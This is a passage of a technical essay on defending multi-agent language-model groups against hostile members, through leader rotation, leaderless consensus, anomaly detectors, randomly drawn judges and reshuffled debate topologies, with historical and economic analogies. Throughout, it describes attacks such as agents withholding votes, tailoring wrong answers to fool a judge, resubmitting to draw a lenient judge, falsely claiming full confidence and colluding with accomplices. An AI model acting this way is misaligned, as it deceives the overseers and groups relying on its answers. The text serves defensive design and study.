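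These estimates assume that honest leaders always succeed, but an honest leader can fail when members compare its answer with their own. Suppose all seven agents rank the answers the same way, without ties, and each honest agent votes for the leader only if its own answer is worse than the leader's. The group draws a new leader independently for each round. In the cases with two hostile agents, those agents never vote for an honest leader, and their own proposals always fail.

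| | Four votes needed | Five votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders that can succeed, nobody hostile | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Average rounds until success, nobody hostile | 1.75 | 2.3 |
| Leaders that can succeed, two hostile | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Average rounds until success, two hostile | 3.5 | 7 |

With the stricter quorum, a group without any hostile members already needs more than two rounds on average. Two hostile members triple that. The increase comes entirely from the votes they withhold from honest leaders, since the average would stay at 2.3 if they approved every honest leader's answer. Rotating the leader doesn't solve this problem, because hostile agents can vote in every round. (Ties make agreement easier. On a multiple-choice question, several agents may give equally good answers and vote for one another.)

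Both objections depend on the group considering only one proposal at a time. In Trusted MultiLLMN, the other models have already written answers and sent them to the leader by the end of the first vote. After a failed round, the group therefore has seven answers but has voted on only one. The leader could put all seven to a vote instead, and the quality of its own answer would then matter no more than the quality of any other.

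A hostile leader could still leave out a good answer or delay the vote, so rotation would be useful. The agents could prevent omissions by sending their answers to everyone. A smaller change is to draw three leaders at once. If only two agents are hostile, at least one of the three proposals comes from an honest leader, and the group doesn't have to wait for hostile leaders to fail before it gets that proposal.

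### Agreement without a leader

Jo's own system, DecentLLMs, has workers and evaluators but no leader. The workers answer the question independently and send their answers to all the evaluators. Each evaluator gives every answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria: whether it contradicts known facts, invents facts, departs from the instructions, ignores the context, or reasons illogically. The evaluators exchange their scores, and each combines them in the same way. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

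To combine the scores, DecentLLMs uses the geometric median. It treats one evaluator's five scores for an answer as a point in five-dimensional space, and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' points:

$$s=\arg\min_z\sum_{k}\lVert z-A^k\rVert.$$

With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. Suppose three honest evaluators score an answer 80, 82 and 85, and two hostile ones score it 0. The average falls to 49, but the median is still 80. The hostile evaluators can pull the median down only as far as the lowest honest score.

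This protection is weaker when honest evaluators disagree. In Jo's example, eight honest evaluators, each a different language model, gave the same wrong answer total scores ranging from 17 to 94 out of 100. The winning answer was correct, with a combined score of 88.2, but a wrong answer scored 83.0 and ranked above two correct ones.

On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, DecentLLMs got 71 right. Jo estimated that a system with a two-thirds quorum would get 64 and one with a simple majority would get 50. Rather than run those systems, Jo ranked the workers' answers and assumed that the leader had roughly the worst answer that could still pass. With nine workers, that is the fourth-best answer for a two-thirds quorum and the fifth-best for a majority. If the group drew its leaders at random until one succeeded, the accepted answer would often be better. The comparison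 therefore shows how much a mediocre leader can reduce accuracy, but exaggerates the average reduction. The seven-question difference between DecentLLMs and the two-thirds system could also be partly chance.

Some evaluators also had the advantage of being much stronger models than the workers. The workers were small models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, while the evaluators included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. In a group where every agent runs the same model, the evaluators might be worse at picking out the best answer.

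DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach agreement regardless of how many agents were hostile, while the delays of the two leader-based designs rose almost linearly with the number of hostile agents. Jo simulated their communication patterns and assumed that all the hostile agents led first, one after another. For two hostile agents among seven, that order has a probability of 4.8% with a shuffle and 8.2% with independent draws. The delays for the leader-based designs therefore apply to a group that is unlucky or whose attacker controls the order, not to a typical random selection of leaders.

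Neither Jo nor Luo and colleagues compared a rotating leader with a permanent one in a group of live language-model agents that included a planted attacker. The wasted-round figures above are calculations, and they don't measure how much a planted attacker could achieve by persuasion during its turn as leader.

DecentLLMs also has stricter requirements than an ordinary honest majority. It needs

$$f_w<\left\lfloor\frac{N_w-1}{2}\right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad f_e<\left\lfloor\frac{N_e-1}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

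where $f_w$ of the $N_w$ workers and $f_e$ of the $N_e$ evaluators are hostile. Seven evaluators can include two hostile ones, the same number that HotStuff tolerates among seven members. If a group of seven splits into three workers and four evaluators, the formulas allow no hostile agents at all. In larger groups the leaderless design does better, since it tolerates nearly half of each group and HotStuff less than a third. In return, it has to assume that every message arrives within a known time, which HotStuff does not.

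Jo tested the limit with eight honest evaluators and a growing number of hostile ones, which gave full marks to a hostile worker and zero to everyone else. The system picked a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators, but with seven it picked the hostile worker's answer, although honest evaluators were still in the majority. The hostile workers in these tests inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random, so their answers were easy to recognize as bad. Fewer hostile evaluators would probably be enough to make a plausible wrong answer win.

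### Letting every agent filter its own messages

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, remove the separate evaluators too. In their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent starts with its own answer and rates how likely it is to be correct. In every round, it does the following:

1. It sends its answer to its neighbors.
2. It rates each neighbor's answer itself, without relying on how confident the neighbor claims to be.
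3. Among the answers it rates below its own, it discards the $F$ worst, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. The designer sets $F$ to the largest number of unreliable neighbors that an agent might have.
4. It revises its answer using the ones that remain, and rates the result.

The topology has to give agents enough honest information after this filtering. Lee and colleagues require it to be $(F+1)$-robust, meaning that for any two non-overlapping sets of agents, at least one contains an agent with $F+1$ or more neighbors outside that set. Every agent then has at least $F+1$ neighbors, so it can't discard them all, and the group doesn't break up into isolated parts. A star fails this test for any $F\ge1$ because each spoke reads only the hub.

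The main tests used seven agents: four strong models, two weaker ones and one attacker. On competition-style math problems, a majority of the honest agents ended with the correct answer 78% to 79% of the time, depending on the topology. With the confidence-weighted method of Zheng and colleagues, described in the previous section, a majority did so 38% to 49% of the time. The attacker always claimed full confidence, and that method cannot check such claims.

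Filtering can protect strong agents from a bad discussion without improving them. In another test, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol faced three attackers on problems from a 2025 math competition. The honest agents solved every problem before they exchanged any messages. After six rounds of filtering and revising, their accuracy was 93%, compared with 10% under the confidence-weighted method. They would have done better by not talking to the attackers at all. Weaker models had more room to improve, and their accuracy on a larger set of math problems rose from 42–44% to 55–60%.

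Self-Anchored Consensus takes $n(1+2T)$ model calls for $n$ agents and $T$ rounds. Seven agents would need 91 calls for six rounds, or 21 for a single round. At the end, each agent still has its own answer, so a program has to count votes or select an answer for the user. The protocol also depends on the agents' ability to judge answers. An agent that is confidently wrong may discard correct answers and keep its mistake.

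Lee and colleagues criticize Trusted MultiLLMN for the overhead of changing leaders, and DecentLLMs for being fragile when evaluators disagree. In the abstract of their conference paper, they call leader-based coordination in general susceptible to manipulation. But their experiments compare Self-Anchored Consensus only with the confidence-weighted method, so they don't show how it compares with rotating the leader.

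### Keeping the hub and guarding it

Some groups need a permanent hub, for example because a new leader would lack the context the old one had built up. These groups can concentrate their defenses on the hub instead of rotating it, since a compromised hub tends to stand out, as noted earlier.

The measurements in *BlindGuard* are consistent with this. In one set of tests, attackers tampered with the instructions of three agents. Of the four layouts tested, the star had the highest attack success rate with no defense and the lowest with the detector on.

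| Layout | Attack success, no defense | Attack success with BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 50% | 22% |
| Chain | 42% | 24% |
| Random | 42% | 30% |
| Tree | 33% | 24% |

The detector was also most accurate in the star. Given one compromised agent and one clean one, it rated the compromised agent as more suspicious about 86% of the time, compared with 75% to 80% in the other layouts. It added about two seconds to a three-round discussion that took half a minute. But the three compromised agents did not have to include the hub, so these results don't measure how well the detector catches a hostile hub. The detector was also set to flag exactly three agents, the number that were compromised. When it used a fixed threshold of suspicion instead, attacks in the star succeeded 27% of the time.

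A group that cuts off its hub needs a new one, and choosing the replacement at random prevents an outside attacker from preparing it in advance.

*MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the agents' positions fixed and randomizes the inspectors. It scores each agent by how many others it connects to, how often it lies on the shortest path between others, and how quickly it can reach the rest of the group. Only the top-scoring 30% get routine checks. For each check, the system draws a few small models, called sentries, from a pool of auditors. The message goes through if all the sentries approve it; otherwise, a panel of larger models decides by majority vote. When the system finds a bad message, it also checks the agents that supplied the information, so an agent outside the top 30% can still be checked if its false claim reaches a more central one.

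The design assumes that fewer than a third of the auditors are hostile. The main tests used six auditors, so at most one could be hostile, and any three sentries included at least two honest ones. If one auditor is hostile and each honest sentry independently misses a bad message 20% of the time, three randomly chosen sentries all approve it about 2.4% of the time. A single permanent auditor would miss it 20% of the time if honest and could approve it every time if compromised.

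Wang and colleagues tested groups of six workers, one of them malicious. When groups in a star layout answered common-sense questions, the attacks reduced accuracy from 92% to 69%. A single auditor raised it to 85%, and MAS-Shield raised it to 91%. On a set of simple factual questions, the star lost more accuracy than any other layout, falling from 98% to 57%, and MAS-Shield restored it to 97%. Across all the tests, MAS-Shield recovered 92.5% of the accuracy lost to the attacks.

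A group that keeps the same hub still needs a secure lottery, because its protection then depends on how the sentries are drawn. Wang and colleagues assume that this draw is fair and unpredictable, and suggest threshold signatures or verifiable random functions for groups without a trusted operator.

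## Drawing judges and reviewers at random

MAS-Shield draws its sentries, which act as judges, by lot, as Athens did for its courts in the fourth century BC. *Aristotle's Athenaion Politeia 65,2*, an article about the tokens jurors received on entering a court, puts Athenian juries at 200 to 1,000 citizens or more. Earlier jurors seem to have sat in the same court for long periods, so a litigant could find out well in advance whom to bribe. The later system chose the jurors on the day of the trial.

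*The Athenian Constitution*, by Aristotle, describes how Athens assigned jurors to courts by lot, using twenty rooms for the draws and a hundred chests. Each juror carried a boxwood ticket with his name and one of ten letters. He dropped it into the chest marked with his letter, and a servant shook the tickets before the draw. Another lot decided which letter was posted over each court. A man therefore arrived without knowing whether he would serve or which case he would hear.

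A defendant who wants to buy a majority on a jury of 500 has to bribe 251 people if he knows who the jurors will be. If officials will draw the jury at random from a pool of about 6,000, he has to bribe roughly 3,000 people in advance to have an even chance of a majority. The lottery doesn't protect against jurors who already favor one side, just as random assignment among agents doesn't remove a planted agent.

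### Measuring the effect on bribery

Nobody can measure how much bribery the Athenian lottery prevented, but economists have tested reassignment in experiments. In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of officials in posts at risk of corruption. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea in a laboratory, and the study appeared in a journal in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*. Half of the participants played firms and half played officials. A round went like this:

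1. The firm could offer the official up to 9 talers, the currency of the experiment. Making an offer cost 2 talers.
2. The official accepted or refused. If she accepted, she received three times the amount. There was also a 0.3% chance that both players were out of the game and lost everything they had earned.
3. The official chose between X and Y. With X, both players earned 36 talers. With Y, the firm earned 56 and the official 30, and each of the 16 other participants lost 3.

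The official always earned 6 talers less by choosing Y, whether or not she had taken a bribe. A purely selfish official would keep the money and choose X, so bribes only worked if officials returned the favor. The instructions didn't mention bribery.

Abbink randomly re-paired the players in each of 30 rounds and compared the results with those of an earlier experiment in which the pairs stayed the same.

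| | Same pair for 30 rounds | New random pairs every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds in which the official chose Y | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average earnings per player and round | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |

Harmful decisions fell by two thirds. The sample was modest, with 18 fixed pairs and nine separate groups of six players who kept meeting one another at random. Both main differences were statistically significant.

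Rotation worked differently here than in Athens. When a firm offered a bribe, it was already dealing with the official who would decide, but it couldn't expect to meet that official again. Officials who took a bribe from a stranger returned the favor less often, and firms could no longer reward a helpful official in the next round.

Later experiments had broadly similar results. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* found that officials in both countries were less likely to return a favor when matched with strangers. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed to returning favors. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but it led officials to accept fewer bribes and make fewer harmful decisions.

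These results are relevant to groups of software agents if a worker and a judge can build up a relationship, for instance because both remember earlier tasks. The judge could then approve the worker's bad answers in return for favorable treatment later. A judge that starts every task with an empty memory has no such relationship, and an attacker who hijacks a judge with a hostile message doesn't need one.

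The best-known field evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there. Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true values were typically higher. Under the reformed system, auditors reported more truthfully, far fewer plants falsely passed as compliant, and the plants reduced their emissions.

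The reform assigned auditors at random, but it also changed how they were paid and how their work was checked. Auditors have less reason to please a client when they don't depend on that client for the next contract, and more reason to be accurate when they expect someone to repeat their measurements. The experiment can't separate these effects, and Duflo and colleagues attribute the improvement to reformed incentives in general. It does support the rule that a worker in a group of agents shouldn't choose its own judge.

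### Random reviewers who still know the subject

Choosing reviewers by an even lottery works poorly for a paper on a subject like protein chemistry, because most people in the pool may know nothing about it. Scientific conferences usually give each pair of reviewer and paper a similarity score, based on the reviewer's past work and bids for papers they would like to read. A program then finds the assignment with the highest total score. A reviewer who wants to help a friend or block a rival can cheat by bidding for that person's paper and against all the others.

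Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, keep the scores but limit how likely any reviewer is to get any particular paper. Let $S_{rp}$ be the similarity of reviewer $r$ and paper $p$, and $F_{rp}$ the probability that the reviewer gets the paper. The program solves

$$\max_F\ \sum_r\sum_p S_{rp}F_{rp}$$

subject to

$$\sum_p F_{rp}\le L,\qquad \sum_r F_{rp}=m,\qquad 0\le F_{rp}\le Q_{rp}.$$

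The first condition limits each reviewer to $L$ papers, the second gives every paper $m$ reviewers, and the third applies the cap $Q_{rp}$, which the organizers choose. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with millions of variables. If every cap is 1, the result is the ordinary best assignment.

The program then turns the probabilities into an assignment. It has to draw the pairings together, because drawing each one separately would leave some papers with five reviewers and others with none. Suppose there are two reviewers and two papers, and each paper needs one reviewer. Reviewer 1 should get paper A with probability 0.7 and paper B with probability 0.3, and reviewer 2 the reverse. The program can raise the two larger probabilities by 0.3, which makes those pairings certain, or lower them by 0.7, which rules them out. Either way, it changes the other two probabilities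 by the same amount in the opposite direction. If it raises the larger two 70% of the time, every paper gets exactly one reviewer and every pairing occurs as often as planned. With more reviewers and papers, the program repeats this step until no uncertain pairings are left.

Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. Each paper needed three reviewers, and no reviewer could get more than six papers. They capped the chance of each pairing at 50%, which gives each paper at least six possible reviewers. The resulting assignment kept 90.8% of the best possible total similarity and took 41 seconds to calculate.

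They also simulated a dishonest reviewer who bid for one paper and against all the others. Under the ordinary method, the reviewer with the eighth-best expertise for the paper never got it without bidding and always got it by bidding dishonestly. Even the reviewer who ranked hundredth succeeded more than a quarter of the time. The cap kept the chance of success at or below 50%. It slightly raised the chances of some reviewers whose expertise was far from the paper's subject, because the lottery considers more people for each paper. Their chances remained low, and organizers may notice such odd bids.

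Even with a 50% cap, someone who tries to cheat at two conferences has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once if each attempt has a 50% chance. The method also doesn't stop reviewers from striking a deal after they learn their assignments. Jecmen and colleagues could measure its effect on manipulation only in simulations, because nobody knows which reviewers at a real conference are dishonest.

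Groups of agents face the same choice between skill and unpredictability. Suppose a group has five judges that answer legal questions correctly 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 65% of the time. An attacker knows each judge's probability of being drawn and can compromise one judge before the draw.

| Rule for choosing the judge | Average accuracy without an attack | Chance that the attacker gets the judge |
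|---|---|---|
| Always the best judge | 95% | 100% |
| Best match, no judge above 50% | 92.5% | 50% |
| Best match, no judge above 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Even draw | 80% | 20% |

The 50% cap halves the attacker's chance and lowers accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 15 points for the even draw. These losses depend on how steeply skill falls off after the best few judges, so a group with five equally good judges might as well use the even draw.

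The method of Jecmen and colleagues can also keep closely associated reviewers, such as those at one university, from reviewing the same paper. When they divided the ICLR reviewers randomly into groups of 15 and allowed at most one reviewer per group on each paper, the total similarity didn't fall any further. With only three very large groups, it fell by less than 1%. This works when every reviewer belongs to exactly one group. With arbitrary limits on which pairs may serve together, the problem is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known for solving it in general. A group of agents could similarly allow at most one judge per underlying model on each panel.

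### An answer written for one judge

A worker that wants a bad answer accepted can tailor it to the judge's weaknesses instead of compromising the judge. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) lists several known weaknesses, including preferences for answers of a certain length, answers that appeal to authority and the judge's own writing.

Suppose the group has five judges. A worker studies one of them and writes a wrong answer that fools this judge with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability $b$. If the group always uses the judge that the worker studied, the worker succeeds 90% of the time. If it draws one of the five at random after the worker has submitted the answer, the probability is

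$$\frac{0.9+4b}{5}.$$

This is 0.26 when $b=0.1$ and 0.82 when $b=0.8$, so the lottery helps very little in the second case. If all five judges are copies of one model with the same instructions, $b$ is 0.9 and the lottery doesn't help at all.

Adding judges to the pool can't lower the worker's probability of success below $b$. With $n$ judges, that probability is $b+(0.9-b)/n$. Expanding the pool from five to twenty judges lowers it from 26% to 14% if $b=0.1$, but only from 82% to 80.5% if $b=0.8$.

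Asking several judges to vote can help or hurt. The following figures assume that the judges err independently on any given answer.

| Chance of fooling each of the other four | One random judge | Majority of three random judges | Majority of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 11% | 5% |
| 50% | 58% | 62% | 65% |
| 80% | 82% | 92% | 96% |

When the other judges are hard to fool, they outvote the one the worker targeted. Asking every judge is then safest, and drawing judges at random mainly saves model calls. But if the other judges are also easy to fool, a vote raises the worker's chance of success from likely to nearly certain.

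A worker that knows its judge will look for that judge's particular weakness, but a lottery also gives it a reason to look for tricks that work on every judge. With $b=0.1$, such a trick works better than an answer tailored to one judge if it fools every judge more than 26% of the time. A group that tests its lottery only against tailored answers would miss these tricks.

The worker can also submit the answer again. If each submission has a 26% chance of success and goes to a newly drawn judge, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 59%, assuming independent verdicts. This comes close to letting the worker choose its own judge, as the plants in Gujarat did. The group can prevent this by letting a rejection stand unless the answer has changed substantially, and by limiting the number of attempts.

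### How different the judges really are

The value of the lottery therefore depends on $b$, and research on model judges gives only indirect evidence about $b$. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models from various companies wrote questions, answered them and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. Across the 66 pairs of judges, the average correlation between the two judges' scores was 0.609, where 1 would mean that the scores always moved together and 0 that they were unrelated.

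This number measures agreement, not shared mistakes. Two judges might agree because both recognize good answers or because both like confident prose. Margalit and colleagues warn that judges whose scores are correlated may share preferences, training data or systematic errors. To estimate $b$, someone would have to collect wrong answers that fooled one judge and test how often they fooled the others.

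Other results suggest that many models share some weaknesses. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found that language models judging search results significantly favored search systems that used language models. Judges from several companies might all have this bias, in which case drawing one at random wouldn't remove it. Balog and colleagues also describe earlier research in which most of the models tested could mistake an irrelevant text for a relevant one if someone had inserted words from the search query at random places. An attacker can use this trick without knowing which judge will read the text.

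They also recount a case from a 2024 competition for search systems, in which a team built its entry specifically for a single, publicly known automatic judge. That judge ranked the entry fifth, while human assessors ranked it 28th. Drawing the judge at random from several models might have prevented this, but only if the other models didn't share the known judge's weaknesses.

Judges from different companies likely share fewer weaknesses than copies of one model, but how many fewer is uncertain. Giving copies different names or personalities probably doesn't change much, since the same model still reads the answers. A team can measure $b$ for its own judges by writing answers designed to fool each one and testing them on the others.

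When a pool has several copies of one model, the lottery should also give equal chances to models rather than to agents. Suppose three of five judges run on the same model and the other two run on two different ones. If the group draws evenly among the five judges and $b=0.1$ between models, a worker that writes for the most common model succeeds with probability $(3\times0.9+2\times0.1)/5=0.58$. If the group first draws one of the three models evenly and then a judge that runs on it, the probability falls to about 37%.

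### What a change of judge does to the scores

Judges that differ are harder to fool with a single answer, but they also give honest workers less predictable results because some are stricter than others. In the experiment by Margalit and colleagues, the models varied markedly in the average scores they gave, and those that received higher scores from their peers tended to be stricter. The experiment included only 12 models, so this link between scores received and strictness may not hold more widely.

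Guerra and colleagues found even less agreement among four smaller models, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is no better than chance. This isn't directly comparable with the correlation of 0.609. If one judge gives three answers 3, 4 and 5 points and another gives them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect, but alpha is below 1 because the second judge is stricter. The two studies also used different models and questions.

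Judges can respond to the same information in opposite ways. Guerra and colleagues asked a model a question, showed it the opinions of six invented people and had it answer again. Judges then rated the second answer twice, once without seeing the opinions and once after reading them. The answer was identical both times, so any systematic change in the rating came from the judge.

The researchers summarized each judge's reaction as a number. It is positive if seeing the opinions raises the rating when all six people are right and lowers it when all six are wrong. It is negative if the opposite happens. These are the results for questions about common misconceptions:

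| Judge | Reaction to the six opinions |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.637 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.008 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.237 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.327 |

Two more capable judges, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, also had negative values, although Guerra and colleagues estimated these separately and the sizes aren't comparable. If hostile agents fill a discussion with a false claim, Mistral will on average lower its rating of an answer and Gemma will raise it. An honest worker's score then depends partly on which judge the group draws. The average for the four judges in the table is only about 0.02, so a panel of all four would largely cancel the effect, but a different four might not.

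A simpler remedy is to show the judge only the question and the answer, which removes this source of variation and prevents other agents from pressuring the judge. But the judge also loses any useful evidence in the discussion. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge could first rate the answer alone, then read the discussion and report whether its rating changes.

Better information about the task can also make judges more reliable. When the four models rated answers on a five-point scale, they scored answers known to be right an average of 1.59 points higher than answers known to be wrong. The difference grew to 3.30 points when Guerra and colleagues gave the judges the correct answer for comparison. A group rarely has the correct answer, but it may have something similar, such as a test that a program must pass.

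### How a panel reduces the noise

Suppose the scores that randomly drawn judges give the same answer have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the group averages the scores of $k$ independent judges, the standard deviation of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Four judges therefore halve the noise of one judge, and it takes 16 to halve it again. If the judges' errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the standard deviation is instead

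$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}}.$$

However many judges the group adds, this never falls below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$, because averaging can't remove a mistake that all the judges share.

The next table uses an illustrative standard deviation of 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. In the last column, two answers differ in quality by one point. Each has its own panel of independent judges, whose errors follow a normal distribution.

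| Judges per answer | Noise, independent errors | Noise, errors correlated at 0.3 | Chance that the worse answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 15% |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 4% |

When judges' errors are independent, going from one judge to three removes more noise than going from three to nine. When their errors are correlated, the first two extra judges provide most of the benefit, and going from five to nine hardly helps.

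Groups can avoid some of the noise by having the same judge score all the answers to a question. A strict judge then lowers every score by about the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. In *Agents-as-Peers*, nearly every judge scored nearly every answer. When Margalit and colleagues corrected the scores for strictness, the top five models stayed in the same order and no model moved by more than two places. Conferences can't do this, because no reviewer can read all 911 papers, but six agents usually produce few enough answers for one judge to read them all.

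The order of the answers should also change from judge to judge. Margalit and colleagues found that the answer listed first scored 0.39 points higher when the order was fixed than when it was random. One model always held that position, so the difference may partly reflect how judges reacted to that model. Shuffling the answers takes no extra model calls, and it prevents a worker from gaining an advantage by getting its answer listed first.

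If a panel may include a hostile judge, taking the median of the judges' scores, as DecentLLMs does, is safer than averaging them, though the median removes slightly less ordinary noise.

### When the judges are also competitors

Small groups may not have separate judges, so the agents that write the answers also have to judge them. The first precaution is to keep agents from judging their own answers. In the experiment by Margalit and colleagues, most models gave their own answers higher scores than their peers did. On a set of questions with known answers, peer scores correlated with the models' actual accuracy at 0.904, compared with 0.538 for self-assigned scores. Organizers can enforce this rule in the linear program for assigning reviewers by setting the cap for an agent and its own answer to zero.

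Barring agents from scoring their own answers isn't enough, because an agent can still improve its position by marking down its rivals. Suppose six agents score one another, and the agent with the highest average from the other five wins. If every agent scores honestly, B wins with an average of 8.0 and A comes second with 7.5. But if A gives B a 4 instead of an 8, B's average falls to 7.2 and A wins.

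In *Sum of Us* (2011), which Margalit and colleagues draw on, Noga Alon, Felix Fischer and colleagues studied how a group can choose among its own members without this problem. A selection rule is impartial if nothing an agent reports about the others can change its own chance of winning. A group can achieve this by splitting at random, so that three of the six agents write answers and the other three judge them. The judges can't win, so they gain nothing by being unfair. If the group needs two winners, each half can judge the other, and the group takes the best agent from each half.

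When there can be only one winner, the split excludes the best answer half of the time, because the agent that would have given it is among the judges. The group can avoid this by having outside judges score all six answers, as DecentLLMs does with its separate evaluators. An impartial rule also only stops agents from helping themselves. A planted agent can still give an accomplice full marks whenever the draw puts the two in different halves, which happens 60% of the time with six agents.

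## Reshuffling who talks to whom

Even when a group picks its judge at random, its agents can influence one another before the judge reads anything. The group can also pick each agent's neighbors at random and change them during the discussion, so that no agent has the same readers throughout. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of systems in which agents discuss a question before answering it, found that only 9.9% of approaches change the connections between agents during the discussion. Most of these change them in response to how the discussion is going rather than at random.

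Changing which agents are connected makes it harder to attack the group from outside. *Illusion* (2026) considers an attacker who reconstructs the topology from leaked messages and then attacks the most important agents. If the group redraws its connections every round, a map of round three is out of date in round four. If all agents also have about the same number of readers, the map contains no hub to attack. But a malicious agent planted inside the group doesn't need a map, and reshuffling puts it in contact with more of the other agents.

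### Two random peers in every round

Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of Liverpool tested a very simple random rule in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026). Eight copies of one model first answer a question independently. In each later round, every agent draws two different peers at random from the other seven, reads their answers from the previous round and revises its own. It can draw the same peer again in later rounds. The majority answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

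They compared this rule with several others in which agents also read two peers per round. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini on five question sets, and discussions lasted 14 rounds unless the table lists a different number.

| Whom each agent reads | Average accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| The same two neighbors (ring) | 76.27% | 57,250 |
| One fixed neighbor and one random peer | 77.07% | 57,520 |
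| Two random peers | 76.87% | 57,380 |
| Peers chosen by a learned method | 76.27% | 57,590 |
| Two random peers, stopped at round 3 | 77.33% | 12,360 |

The differences in accuracy are mostly noise. Each figure averages five runs, and based on the variation between runs, the 0.6-point gap between random peers and the ring has a standard error of about 0.7 points, if the question sets vary independently. Stopping at round 3, after two rounds of reading and revising, did save tokens, using about a fifth as many.

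Wang and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with four models on three sets of questions. Neither the ring nor a method that adapts to disagreement had a clear advantage over random peers in any of the 12 cases. The effect of stopping early was less consistent. GPT-4.1 lost 4.7 points on grade-school math when it stopped at round 3, while GPT-5.6 Luna gained four points on difficult science questions.

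These results suggest that a group of identical agents can reshuffle its connections without losing accuracy. They are weaker evidence that a group of specialists can do the same. Copies of the same model are about equally useful to read, but a programming agent that is randomly assigned two legal agents as peers might learn very little from them.

### Choosing who corrects whom

Feng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PEAR*, also change the connections every round, but base them on the agents' answers. Their system has five agents and works like this:

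1. Each agent answers independently and rates its confidence from 1 to 5.
2. A program starts with a fixed pattern of connections in which every position receives criticism from two others. It tries out different ways of assigning the agents to the positions, which changes who criticizes whom.
3. It scores each assignment and draws one at random, strongly favoring high scores.
4. The agents criticize the answers of the peers assigned to them. Each recipient accepts or rejects every criticism, then revises its answer and confidence.
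5. The program updates its record of how persuasive each agent has been, and the process repeats from step 2. After five rounds, the majority answer wins.

The score has three parts:

$$S=0.4\,T-0.7\,I-0.7\,L.$$

$T$ is the share of connections in which a confident critic (4 or 5) addresses an unsure agent (3 or lower) that has a different answer. $I$ is the average influence of the critics, counting each critic once for every agent it addresses. $L$ is a penalty for critics with a confidence of 1 or 2. An agent's influence $\rho$ starts at zero, and after each round it becomes

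$$\rho_{\text{new}}=\tfrac12\rho_{\text{old}}+\tfrac12 a,$$

where $a$ is the share of the agent's latest criticisms that the recipients accepted. The program therefore tends to give fewer readers to an agent that has already persuaded many others, whether it was right or wrong.

This only works if some positions have more readers than others. If every position has two readers, $I$ and $L$ are the same for all assignments, and only $T$ affects the choice. The description of PEAR fixes how many critics each agent hears but not how many agents each critic addresses. In a worked example, one agent addresses all four others in the first round, and every agent addresses two others in the second. Reassigning agents within one fixed pattern can't produce both rounds, so the example must allow more freedom than the description.

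PEAR had the highest accuracy in all 24 combinations of six models and four sets of questions. The averages below come from the results for each combination.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| PEAR | 74.8% |
| Two random peers per round | 69.0% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 69.0% |
| Fixed chain | 68.1% |
| Fixed ring | 67.9% |
| Fixed star | 67.4% |

(The text of the paper gives lower averages, such as 70.1% for PEAR and 60.9% for the ring, which don't match its own table. The 5.7-point lead over random peers is the same in both.)

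Wang and colleagues conclude that designers should compare any complicated routing method with random peers before adopting it. Feng and colleagues made that comparison, and their method clearly outperformed random peers. The results are compatible because the Liverpool tests included neither PEAR nor any other rule that sends confident critics to unsure agents who disagree with them. In both papers, blind reshuffling was only slightly better than a ring, by 0.6 points in one and 1.1 points in the other.

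PEAR's advantage seems to come from matching critics with the agents they can help. Under PEAR, 68% of connections joined agents with different answers, compared with 50% when agents drew random peers. Random peers were nearly as good as PEAR at preventing any agent from dominating, scoring 0.972 to PEAR's 0.979 on a scale where 1 means perfectly equal influence. The ring scored 0.942 and the chain 0.827.

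Relying on confidence scores is also a weakness, because the agents report their own. A hostile agent can claim a 5 every time, which avoids the low-confidence penalty and makes the program try to connect it with unsure opponents. In the worked example, the most confident agent addressed all four others, and it happened to be right.

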